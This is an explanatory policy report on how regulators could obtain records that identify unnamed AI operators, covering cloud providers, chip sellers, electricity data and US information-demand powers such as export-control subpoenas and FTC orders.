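# How Regulators Can Demand Information About Unidentified AI Developers and Users

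## What is an information demand about someone the regulator cannot name?

An information demand is a legally binding order from a public authority to produce records or answer questions. Tax offices, competition authorities and securities regulators issue these orders routinely, and they usually know whose affairs they are investigating. A less common kind is the unnamed-person demand, which an authority serves on one party to obtain records about people it cannot yet name. The party that receives the demand is the record-holder, such as a bank or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers over the internet).

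Governments that regulate advanced AI may eventually need to demand information about people they cannot name, because those who build or misuse an AI system often use someone else's hardware. Few authorities have made such a demand in an AI case. Most of the relevant law comes from tax, privacy, export control and energy regulation, and applies to AI only by analogy.

### Three cases

Suppose a regulator learns of a warehouse full of AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors used to train and run AI models. The lease and the electricity contract are in the name of a shell company, a firm with no staff or business of its own, whose only director is an agent who is also a director of hundreds of other firms. The regulator knows where the chips are but not who is behind the company, so it could ask the landlord, the electricity supplier, the bank that paid the bills or the company that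 sold the chips.

The shell company proves little by itself. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, notes that outside investors and developers jointly own some of the data centres it attributes to well-known technology companies, often through a special purpose vehicle (a company created to hold a particular asset). The chip seller may not know who will run the chips either, since manufacturers sometimes deliver them to firms that assemble servers and never deal with the final operator. Even when the buyer is well known, the final user can be unclear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major customer of the chip designer Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China.

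Now suppose that sales records show 5,000 advanced chips entering a country, and the chips are not in any data centre the regulator knows of. The regulator suspects that they form a compute cluster, a set of AI chips networked to work on one task, but does not know who runs it or where it is. The regulator cannot find this out from public information, because as of early 2026 the data centres that Epoch AI had located held only a minority of the world's estimated AI computing capacity, though this reflects the limits of public data more than any concealment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance, proposes looking for hidden clusters through data centre suppliers' documents, satellite and infrared images, and inspections. A domestic regulator could question chip sellers, electricity suppliers and makers of cooling equipment.

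In the last case, the regulator knows what was done but not who did it. Suppose someone uses an account with an AI company to write malicious software, and the software shuts down a hospital's computers. The regulator knows which account was used and at what hour, but the user signed up with a throwaway e-mail address and a prepaid card, so the regulator has neither a name nor a location. It can do without the location at first. It would start by demanding information from the AI company, then use what it learned to approach the payment firm, the e-mail service and the internet provider.

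The name those records lead to may be false. *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*, part of the Norwegian Government's data centre strategy, describes state actors who rent servers in Norwegian data centres while posing as legitimate businesses. The records would then lead to a front, and the regulator would have to make another demand.

### From a named target to an unnamed one

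In an ordinary demand, a regulator suspects that a particular company has broken a rule, finds a statute that lets it ask for the relevant information, and serves the company with a document that describes the records it wants and sets a deadline. The company can comply, negotiate or refuse. If it refuses an administrative subpoena, which a US agency issues without a judge's prior approval, the agency must ask a court to enforce it, and the company can argue there that the agency has exceeded its powers or asked for too much. In other systems, the regulator may be able to fine the company for refusing, and the company can appeal. In both cases, the party with the most to lose receives the demand and can contest it.

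When a regulator cannot name someone, it has to demand information from a record-holder, which has usually done nothing wrong and knows only part of what happened. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, finds that these providers have at a minimum billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. From that, a provider could probably work out how much computing a customer used and whether the work looked like large-scale training. It could not see what data the customer trained on without access to the customer's own code and files.

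The demand also covers innocent people. Since the regulator cannot write "the records of Company X", it has to describe its target by some trait, such as by asking about every customer who rented more than a given number of chips last spring, or every site that draws more than a given amount of electricity. The electricity demand would include steelworks, cold stores and hospitals. The number of bystanders included depends mostly on what the regulator already knows. In the hospital case, it can give the account number, and the demand may expose one person. In the warehouse case, it can give an address, which exposes the operator and perhaps some other tenants. In the case of the missing chips, it has only a description, and nearly everyone who fits will be a lawful business.

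The person most affected by the demand cannot object, because nobody has told them about it. The record-holder could resist on their behalf, but it would bear the legal costs and may prefer good relations with the regulator to protecting a stranger's privacy. It may not even know which of its customers the regulator is looking for. Some legal systems compensate for this lack of opposition by requiring a judge to examine the demand before the authority serves it. US law does this for the John Doe summons, which the tax authority uses to get information about people it cannot name.

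### Standing duties, surveys and search warrants

Authorities have other ways to obtain information, and the differences matter because each comes with its own conditions.

A standing duty is a continuing obligation to register, report or keep records. It applies to everyone within its terms, and no official has to suspect anybody or send a letter. Company registers and tax returns work like this. The weakness is that people who mean to hide will not file, but their failure to file is then a breach that a regulator can investigate.

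In a statistical survey, an agency questions many businesses so that it can publish totals. Answering may be compulsory, but the law commonly forbids the agency to use a respondent's answers against it. The US Census Bureau, for example, may use the answers it collects only for statistical purposes. A government could use such a survey to learn roughly how many AI chips its companies operate without giving the AI regulator any company's name. Agencies sometimes also use the word "survey" for compulsory questionnaires with weaker protection, so the statute that authorizes the questions is a better guide to how the answers are protected than the title.

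A criminal search warrant lets officers enter a place and take things, whereas an information demand requires the recipient to find the records and hand them over. A judge or magistrate normally issues the warrant. In the United States, officers must show probable cause and describe the place and the things they are looking for, but they need not know the owner's name. Police with good evidence of a crime could therefore search the warehouse without knowing who operated it, but they could not get a conventional warrant for the 5,000 missing chips because they would have no address to search. Online, a warrant is often more like a demand, because officers serve it on a company and the company's staff retrieve the data.

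### Chips, clusters and training compute

The size of a cluster can determine whether a regulator has anything to investigate, so it helps to know how computing power, or "compute", is measured. Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, can perform about 10^15 operations per second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) at the 16-bit precision often used in training, and about twice as many at the coarser 8-bit precision. Epoch AI converts other chips into "H100 equivalents" by comparing their 8-bit speeds. On that scale, Google's recent TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

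Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. It is a count, like the distance a car has travelled, while a cluster's capacity is a speed. The two are connected by a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The 5,000 missing chips would need about 19 months to do the same work.

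Both kinds of figure appeared in Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the order's terms while it was in force. Companies had to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre that had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could exceed 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100s in 16-bit operations but about half as many in 8-bit operations, so a rule that doesn't specify the precision leaves room for dispute over whether a cluster meets the threshold.

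The order's restriction to a "single data centre" matters just as much. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" more broadly, for any amount of compute that can be viewed as one system, even when its parts are far apart. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each, working on the same model, would match the month-long training run in the example above, but none would come near the order's threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses separate clusters of this size as its example of what regulators might miss, and recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of looking for buildings. Electricity use is a poor guide to sites of this size. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole AI data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips alone, so a 5,000-chip site would use around 7 megawatts. By comparison, CoreWeave,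 a newer cloud company that specialises in AI, had 850 megawatts of active capacity at about the end of 2025.

None of these thresholds helps with the misused account. Its user only sent requests to a finished model, a step called inference, and one person's requests use far less computing than a training run. Sastry and colleagues also point out that most AI developers rent their chips and use them remotely, so even a complete list of who owns each cluster would not show who was using it.

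### The underlying duty

A cluster is "unregistered" only where the law requires somebody to declare it and nobody has. The underlying duty is the obligation whose possible breach justifies a demand. Without such a duty, there is no breach to suspect. Some agencies, including many in the United States, may demand records just to check that nobody is breaking the law, but this still requires a law that someone could be breaking.

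In 2024, a US company that had a computing cluster above the threshold in Executive Order 14110 and did not report it to the government was failing to meet a legal duty. The order has since been revoked and no longer imposes that duty, even though the cluster and any danger it poses may be the same.

Most jurisdictions have no general register of AI clusters. Norway comes closer, with a legally required register of data centres of all kinds. *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), the annual report of Nkom, the communications authority that keeps the register, counts 84 operating data centres and 54 commercial operators at the end of 2025. According to the Norwegian Government, operators must register before they begin work and must give their name and address, the site's location, the services they provide and their subscribed electrical capacity, among other details. The government does not list the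 number or type of AI chips. The owner of an undeclared data centre in Norway may therefore be in breach, but a registered operator who installs a large number of AI chips does not have to declare them as a separate cluster.

A bill now before the US Congress would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Seven sites the size of the hypothetical 5,000-chip cluster would each fall below that threshold if the law treated them separately. A full register of clusters exists mainly in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require anyone with a cluster above a set size to declare it, and national authorities would compare the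 declarations with records of where the chips had gone. Under such a law, 5,000 chips missing from the declarations would be a reason to suspect a breach, provided the threshold was low enough to cover them.

A regulator without such a law must find another duty to rely on. The hospital case is the easiest, because ordinary criminal law forbids the attack whether or not there is a register. The warehouse is harder. Its operator may have breached export controls to obtain the chips, or evaded tax, and either suspicion could support a demand from the authority that enforces those rules. That authority could ask for records relevant to the export or the tax, but it could not use the demand simply to find out who is training large models. An AI regulator with no powers over exports or tax could not issue the demand.

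## Who holds records that could identify an unknown AI operator?

A regulator with a duty to enforce still has to decide whom to ask. An AI operator needs chips, a building, electricity and money, and often gets each from a different business. A bank may know who owns a company but nothing about its computers, and an electricity supplier may know that a building uses a lot of power but not what happens inside.

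| Record-holder | What its records usually give | Where the trail tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | An account name and a reliable measure of the computing used | The customer gave false details or sublets the chips |
| Chip maker or reseller | The first buyer's name, a delivery address and serial numbers | The buyer resells, leases or moves the chips |
| Customs authority | An importer, an exporter and a description of the goods | The importer is a shell company, or the declaration is incomplete |
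| Data-centre landlord | An address and a tenant's name | The tenant sublets, or the operator owns the building |
| Electricity supplier | An address and a pattern of use | Many other businesses use power in the same way |
| Payment company | A verified name, sometimes including the owner's | Shell companies and prepaid cards |
| Host of downloadable models | An account name and internet addresses | Anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere |

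### Cloud providers

A regulator looking for someone who rents AI chips could start by asking a few companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The dataset does not track who uses the chips. A newer dataset, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates actual use but covers only five of the largest developers, which regulators could easily identify without it.

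In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these providers to verify who their customers are and keep the evidence, a standing duty known as a know-your-customer rule. Banks already had such duties, but US cloud providers did not have to check a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. They suggested starting with customers who used about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so the checks would have affected only a handful of developers.

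For each of these customers, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also collect the birth date, nationality, home address and identity document number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer was subletting to. If a shell company rented the chips, a provider that had made these checks could hand over a person's name as well as the company's.

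Egan and Heim set their threshold in operations because providers already charge by the chip-hour and can easily convert chip-hours into operations. One million hours on an H100, at 10^15 operations per second, is at most 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The real figure for any single model will be lower, since the customer may have left chips idle or divided the time among many small jobs.

Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024, suggesting that providers could protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. They also used privacy policies and interviews with providers, among other sources, to work out what a provider can learn without opening a customer's files. Providers already hold names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers, but customers can fake much of this. Invoices are far more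 reliable because a customer can hardly avoid telling the provider how many chips it wants and for how long. Providers also monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep the service running well, and some record how heavily each chip is used. A customer could disguise these readings, but doing so would probably slow its computing.

A provider can therefore be more certain of how much computing an account used than of who was behind it. This is a difficulty for a regulator whose main aim is to identify the operator.

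The technical readings can suggest what kind of work an account was used for. Heim and colleagues cite experiments with data from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, in which software distinguished AI work across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves under fairly uniform conditions, and commercial customers' jobs are more varied. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

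Customers can also divide their work among several providers so that none of them sees a large job. Egan and Heim compare this to "structuring", in which people split bank transactions to keep each one below the $10,000 reporting threshold. They suggest that providers share information to catch it, but note that competition law may restrict what rivals can tell one another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes detection as difficult without such sharing. A regulator is better placed to detect this than any single provider, since it could ask all of them the same question and combine their answers. These methods don't help identify operators who own their chips, because those operators have no cloud provider.

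### Chip makers, resellers and customs authorities

If an operator owns its hardware, the chip maker or server manufacturer will normally have the buyer's name, a delivery address and the equipment's serial numbers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies heavily on such records to check operators' declarations. Authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro.

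A sales record may not show who has the chips now, because they can move after the sale. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* describes a Bloomberg investigation into 22 servers that Dell sold to Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company, and that reportedly ended up with a company in Shanghai. Bloomberg used serial numbers to trace the servers to Dell's sale, but it remains unclear how they reached China. Aperia has denied wrongdoing.

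Trade records can show a regulator who received AI chips, but not who uses them over the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced AI Chips*, the Californian company Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The recipients included the data-centre companies Megaspeed and Aolani, which provide cloud services to the Chinese groups Alibaba and ByteDance. The trade records do not establish that anyone broke the law. A buyer's recorded location can also depend on how the seller classifies its customers. When Nvidia began to classify customers by headquarters instead of billing address, it attributed another $7.9 billion of its 2024 billings to customers based in China.

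The buyer's line of business may not be a reliable guide either. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* mentions a small whisky importer that moved into AI in 2025 and has since committed to data-centre deals worth up to $598 million.

A purchase can still arouse suspicion if it does not fit what the regulator knows about the buyer. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes allegations that servers worth about $2.5 billion, sold to a company in Bangkok, went to users in China. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to house them. Nvidia replies that a start-up can use the servers to raise money and secure space. That is a fair point, and it suggests that a shortage of data-centre space is a good reason to question the buyer but weak proof of wrongdoing.

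Customs authorities hold records of goods that cross the border, which typically include the importer, the exporter, the type of goods and the declared value and weight. An AI regulator would usually need a legal power to share information with customs, because it cannot serve a demand on another part of government as it can on a business.

The quality of these trade records depends on the traders who supply them. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold to China* summarises a study by C4ADS, a US non-profit that searched transactions from 2022 to 2025. The study found $13.4 million of advanced Nvidia chips passing through countries including Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS counted only shipments with records that explicitly listed the chips, and some valuable shipments had no figures for cost, weight or freight. The total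 is far less than the $2.5 billion in the Bangkok allegations, so such records probably capture only a small part of the traffic.

### Landlords and electricity suppliers

Many operators own their chips but rent the space. In a colocation data centre, the landlord supplies floor space, power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own machines. The landlord will have a lease, a contact person, a contracted amount of power and probably a visitor log. A regulator can get a location and a tenant's name from these records, but the tenant may be a shell company or may have sublet its racks to someone the landlord doesn't know. The landlord also wouldn't normally know what the machines were computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes undeclared clusters inside known data centres from standalone ones, and if a cluster is on its owner's premises, there is no landlord for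 the regulator to ask.

An operator that owns its building still needs power, and the electricity supplier knows the account holder, the address and how much electricity the site draws at different times. An AI data centre tends to draw a large, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But many other sites have the same pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how authorities might enforce an international AI agreement, lists cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

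An operator can also generate its own electricity, in which case the supplier may see nothing unusual. Privacy law may limit access to any useful records. At best, the regulator gets a list of addresses and then has to rule out the lawful businesses by other means.

### Payment companies and model hosts

Banks often know the most about who is behind a company. To prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, US law requires them to identify their customers, verify beneficial owners, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. These rules apply to AI operators in the same way as to any other customer, so if the shell company in the warehouse case has a bank account, the bank should have a person's name on file.

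That name may still belong to a front. Egan and Heim note that the US Treasury's financial crime unit has struggled with shell companies and responded with a rule requiring companies registered in the country to report, from January 2024, who controls them. In March 2025 it dropped the requirement for companies formed in the United States. Card companies and payment processors generally know less than banks. They record the payer, the recipient, the amount and the date, but often not what the payment was for. If the customer used a prepaid card, as in the hospital case, investigators may be able to trace it only to the shop that sold it.

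Hosts of downloadable models, such as Hugging Face, let developers publish models for others to copy. A host can record which account uploaded a model and which internet addresses downloaded it, and it may know more if users have to log in. These records usually give only hints about who is running a model, because a popular model may have a huge number of downloads, and anyone with a copy can run it or pass it on without contacting the host again. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, finds that oversight of such models has to fall back on the chips that run them. A regulator would then have to return to the cloud providers and chip sellers.

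### How much can outsiders see?

A regulator can learn a good deal about who owns AI chips before it demands any information. Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or about 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. The facilities Epoch AI had identified housed only 15 per cent of all advanced AI chips. It attributed 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

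Nobody traced individual chips. To estimate the big cloud companies' purchases from Nvidia, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and checks the results against the companies' capital spending. A regulator with access to the sales ledgers should do better. A wider search might also raise the figure of 15 per cent, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. Still, public evidence is clearly better at connecting chips with companies than with places, so a regulator that already has a company's name has more reason to ask the company, its landlord or its electricity supplier for an address.

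Whether a site is visible from outside depends mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, somewhat less than Epoch AI's rule of thumb implies. It could fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, but would need cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A site equal to 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one equal to 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

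One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, a very small sample. The paper acknowledges that its 10,000-chip limit rests on a single analysis that intelligence agencies might well improve on. It could not rule out an undetected site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the operator were actively hiding it.

Smaller sites are also far more common. The study cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A cluster of 5,000 missing chips, drawing around 7 megawatts, would fall just below the range in which satellite images work well. Its electricity records would be among those of many other data centres and all the factories and cold stores with a similar load.

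### Detecting training with a power meter

Once a regulator knows of a site, it may want to find out whether anyone is training a model there. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes doing this with an electricity meter. During training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, typically about once a second, so the power they draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips answering users' requests have no such common rhythm. Because the rhythm of real training speeds up and slows down, the paper uses an algorithm that follows a slowly changing frequency.

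They tested the method on simulated five-minute power readings from a data centre that was either running one large training job or serving users. When the operator did not try to hide, the algorithm detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a site that never trained anything large would still set off about three alarms a day, so they also developed a test that combines the evidence from many readings. Against the most effective disguise they tried, which hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, this test caught at least 87 per cent of runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. In small experiments on a real chip, an operator disguising the training needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get an equally good model.

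These results are promising, but they come from a model of a data centre. The part of the model that represents chips serving users had to be constructed for the study and has not been checked against measurements. Other machinery or computing work with a regular cycle could also trigger the alarm.

For a regulator trying to identify an unknown operator, the larger limitation is that the method requires a meter that the authority has installed at a known site and protected from tampering. It cannot find an unreported site or reveal who runs a site. An electricity supplier's ordinary records could not replace the meter, because the method needs at least two readings a second and household and business meters commonly store one every 15 to 60 minutes.

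### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Because small data centres are so hard to find, some researchers prefer to track chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that chips are also more directly relevant to AI rules. More than 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search for data centres would mostly find irrelevant ones, including some that run secret government networks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure of AI activity.

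AI chips also come from very few manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and that three companies make the specialised memory AI chips need. An authority could in principle record every new chip at the factory and follow it to its destination. This would be less useful for tracing the millions of chips already sold, some of which have changed owners several times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that looking for data centres may be enough in domestic regulation, where companies are less able to hide them than a hostile government would be. A national regulator might reasonably begin with the large data centres and use sales records to look for any it has missed.

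The case for tracking chips is stronger if developers can train large models without large data centres. Developers normally put chips close together so that the chips can exchange results over very fast connections. In distributed training, groups of chips at separate sites work alone for longer and communicate less. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modelled whether a developer could train a large model this way at sites too small to register, and found it feasible but increasingly inefficient as the number of sites grows. The largest data centres remain impossible to hide, but inspectors who found a small site might not be able to prove that it was part of anything bigger. Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing, all of which could connect sites that look unrelated.

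How well such records identify an operator will depend on who is behind the sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from decentralised training, to which members of a community contribute their computers. If a single company runs a dozen sites, it probably paid for all of them, and a bank or chip seller might be able to link them. A community project may have no such operator, and its records could lead to hundreds of people who each lent a machine.

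*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses the view of Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, that AI computing is just another form of distributed computing. He argues that a government could control it only by controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. His conclusion depends on distributed training continuing to improve, and it is still unclear how well distributed training can keep up with the most advanced models. As long as it lags behind, the biggest training runs will need buildings that a regulator can find without anyone's records, and smaller runs will be the harder cases.

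## Which powers to demand information could AI regulators use today?

A landlord or chip seller may have useful records, but an authority needs the power to demand them. Whether an existing power would work against an unidentified AI operator depends on whom the authority may question, whether it must name the person it is looking for, whether a judge must approve the demand first, and what the penalty is for refusing. Legislators wrote most of the powers below for other purposes, such as consumer protection or export control, and these cover AI companies only because those companies, like others, sell products and ship chips. The main exception is Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, which was written for AI but is among the least useful powers for finding an unidentified operator.

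### Industrial surveys under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 US law that lets the president steer industry for national defence. Section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, entitles the president to obtain information from "any person" when necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. Since 2003, the section has expressly covered studies of what American industry can supply for defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducts these studies through compulsory questionnaires.

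The Biden administration used the Act to obtain safety test results from AI companies (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but never completed it. The government still uses the survey power regularly. In November 2026, for example, it announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back industrial 3D printing (Newsroom America, 2026, *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers*).

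BIS sends its questionnaire to companies that the government has identified as suppliers or customers in the industry under study. It must therefore know the recipients, but it need not know the people who appear in their answers. Its regulations give the example of asking a company to list the customers who order "widget A". A survey of chip distributors could similarly ask for every customer who bought more than 1,000 AI chips, and the answers might include whoever has the 5,000 missing chips. Private non-disclosure agreements with customers would not excuse a distributor from answering, because the duty to answer overrides them.

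BIS can conduct the survey without a judge's approval. If a company refuses to answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a company that sells thousands of AI chips, so the main deterrents are contempt and prison.

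The survey's purpose is a more serious limit. Before using section 705, officials must define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. A study of how much AI computing capacity the United States has, and who controls it, would fit the Act fairly well, but a search for one hidden operator would be harder to present as a study of the industrial base. BIS may also exempt companies in business for less than a year, so if the buyer is a shell company formed a few months ago, it might not have to respond.

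It is less clear what BIS could do with a suspicious answer. BIS treats all survey responses as confidential, and an official who wilfully discloses them without authority commits a crime. But the regulations restricting disclosure do not expressly forbid BIS to act on what it learns. BIS also enforces US export controls, so a company might reasonably worry that its answers would prompt an export investigation.

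The Act is in force as of early December 2026 but is due to expire on 11 December. Congress moved the expiry date from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026), and President Trump signed the bill on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Another short extension is plausible, as Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists temporary extensions among the likely outcomes for the laws that expire on 11 December. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026), but it let most of the Act lapse in October and November 2025.

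Section 705 states that its powers last for two years after the Act ends, but the Act's expiry clause ends most provisions on a fixed date, and section 705 is not among the exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). These provisions are hard to reconcile, so an agency that relied on the extra two years to demand information could expect the recipient to challenge the demand.

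A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine to $100,000. It would also stop the president from using the power to obtain sensitive personally identifiable information. The bill defines this broadly, including details whose exposure could cause substantial embarrassment or inconvenience. BIS could probably still ask for companies' names, but it might not be able to ask for the identity documents of the people behind them. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but no matching bill had appeared in the Senate by mid-August.

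### Export control investigations

BIS has stronger powers when it suspects that someone has broken export rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS officials inspect the records of anyone subject to those rules, and subpoena any person for documents or testimony. The law does not require them to name a suspect or get a judge's approval first. A court enforces the subpoena if the recipient refuses to comply.

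Exporters must also keep records of their transactions for five years and produce them on request. Failing to do so is itself an export violation, for which BIS can impose a civil penalty of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a shipment of several thousand AI chips, that could be far more than the fine for ignoring a survey. A landlord or electricity supplier that exports nothing would normally have no such records to keep and would face only the subpoena.

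This makes export control law the most practical US tool when chips seem to have gone to a forbidden destination. BIS could ask the chip maker who bought them, then ask the buyer, the freight company and the landlord where they went. In the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, investigators knew the company's name from the start. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put the company on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send it.

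Export law is much less help with chips that stay in the United States. An American company that buys chips from an American distributor and trains a model in Ohio has exported nothing, even if it hides behind a shell company. But on 16 November 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule to close a loophole through which Chinese developers rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. If such a rental can break export rules, BIS has a reason to ask who rents the chips as well as who owns them.

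### The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer protection law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. The FTC can send these orders to individual companies or to a whole class of them, without a judge's approval. Banks are exempt, so the FTC could not use Section 6(b) to get their records of who owns a company. If a recipient refuses, the government can ask a court to order compliance. A company that files late can owe a penalty of several hundred dollars for each day of delay, which is small for a large cloud provider.

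The FTC used its two best-known sets of 6(b) orders on AI to study well-known companies, not to identify unknown developers or users. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information within 45 days about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the effects of their chatbots on children.

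The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) gave each company 14 days to say which questions it could not fully answer and to supply the names and addresses of whoever had the missing information. An order about computing customers could use the same instruction to trace a chain of resellers, with each answer identifying who should receive the next order. But the 2024 order also told companies not to produce sensitive personal information before discussing it with FTC staff. That category included a person's name combined with a birth date, passport number or payment card number, the very details that would reveal who controls a shell company.

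Section 6(b) reports can also take the FTC years to publish, according to the Claims Journal's account of the chatbot orders. In the meantime, the FTC can use the answers to open an investigation or help an existing one.

For a suspected breach, the FTC would normally use a civil investigative demand, an administrative subpoena that can require written answers as well as documents. It can send one to anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant material, not just the suspect. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate, but it need not identify who is responsible. A recipient can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the recipient still refuses, the FTC has to go to court, and the recipient risks contempt only after a judge orders it to comply.

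FTC staff usually need a resolution from the commissioners before they can use these demands. In November 2023 the commissioners approved a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI. The National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update* explains that staff therefore don't need a new resolution for each AI investigation. The FTC must still be investigating an offence that is not specific to AI, such as a deceptive claim, an unfair commercial practice or a breach of competition law. It could use a demand to learn who runs an anonymous website that sells a fraudulent AI product. Training a large model in secret is not, by itself, unfair or deceptive, so the FTC would have little to investigate in the case of the missing chips.

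State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws. In Texas, the attorney general can serve a civil investigative demand on anyone who may have documents relevant to a possible violation, without first going to court. Texas used these demands in August 2025 to question Meta and Character.AI about chatbots that presented themselves as mental health tools. Here too, the recipients were known companies and the subjects of the inquiry. Penalties for refusal vary by state, but a court usually orders the recipient to comply first.

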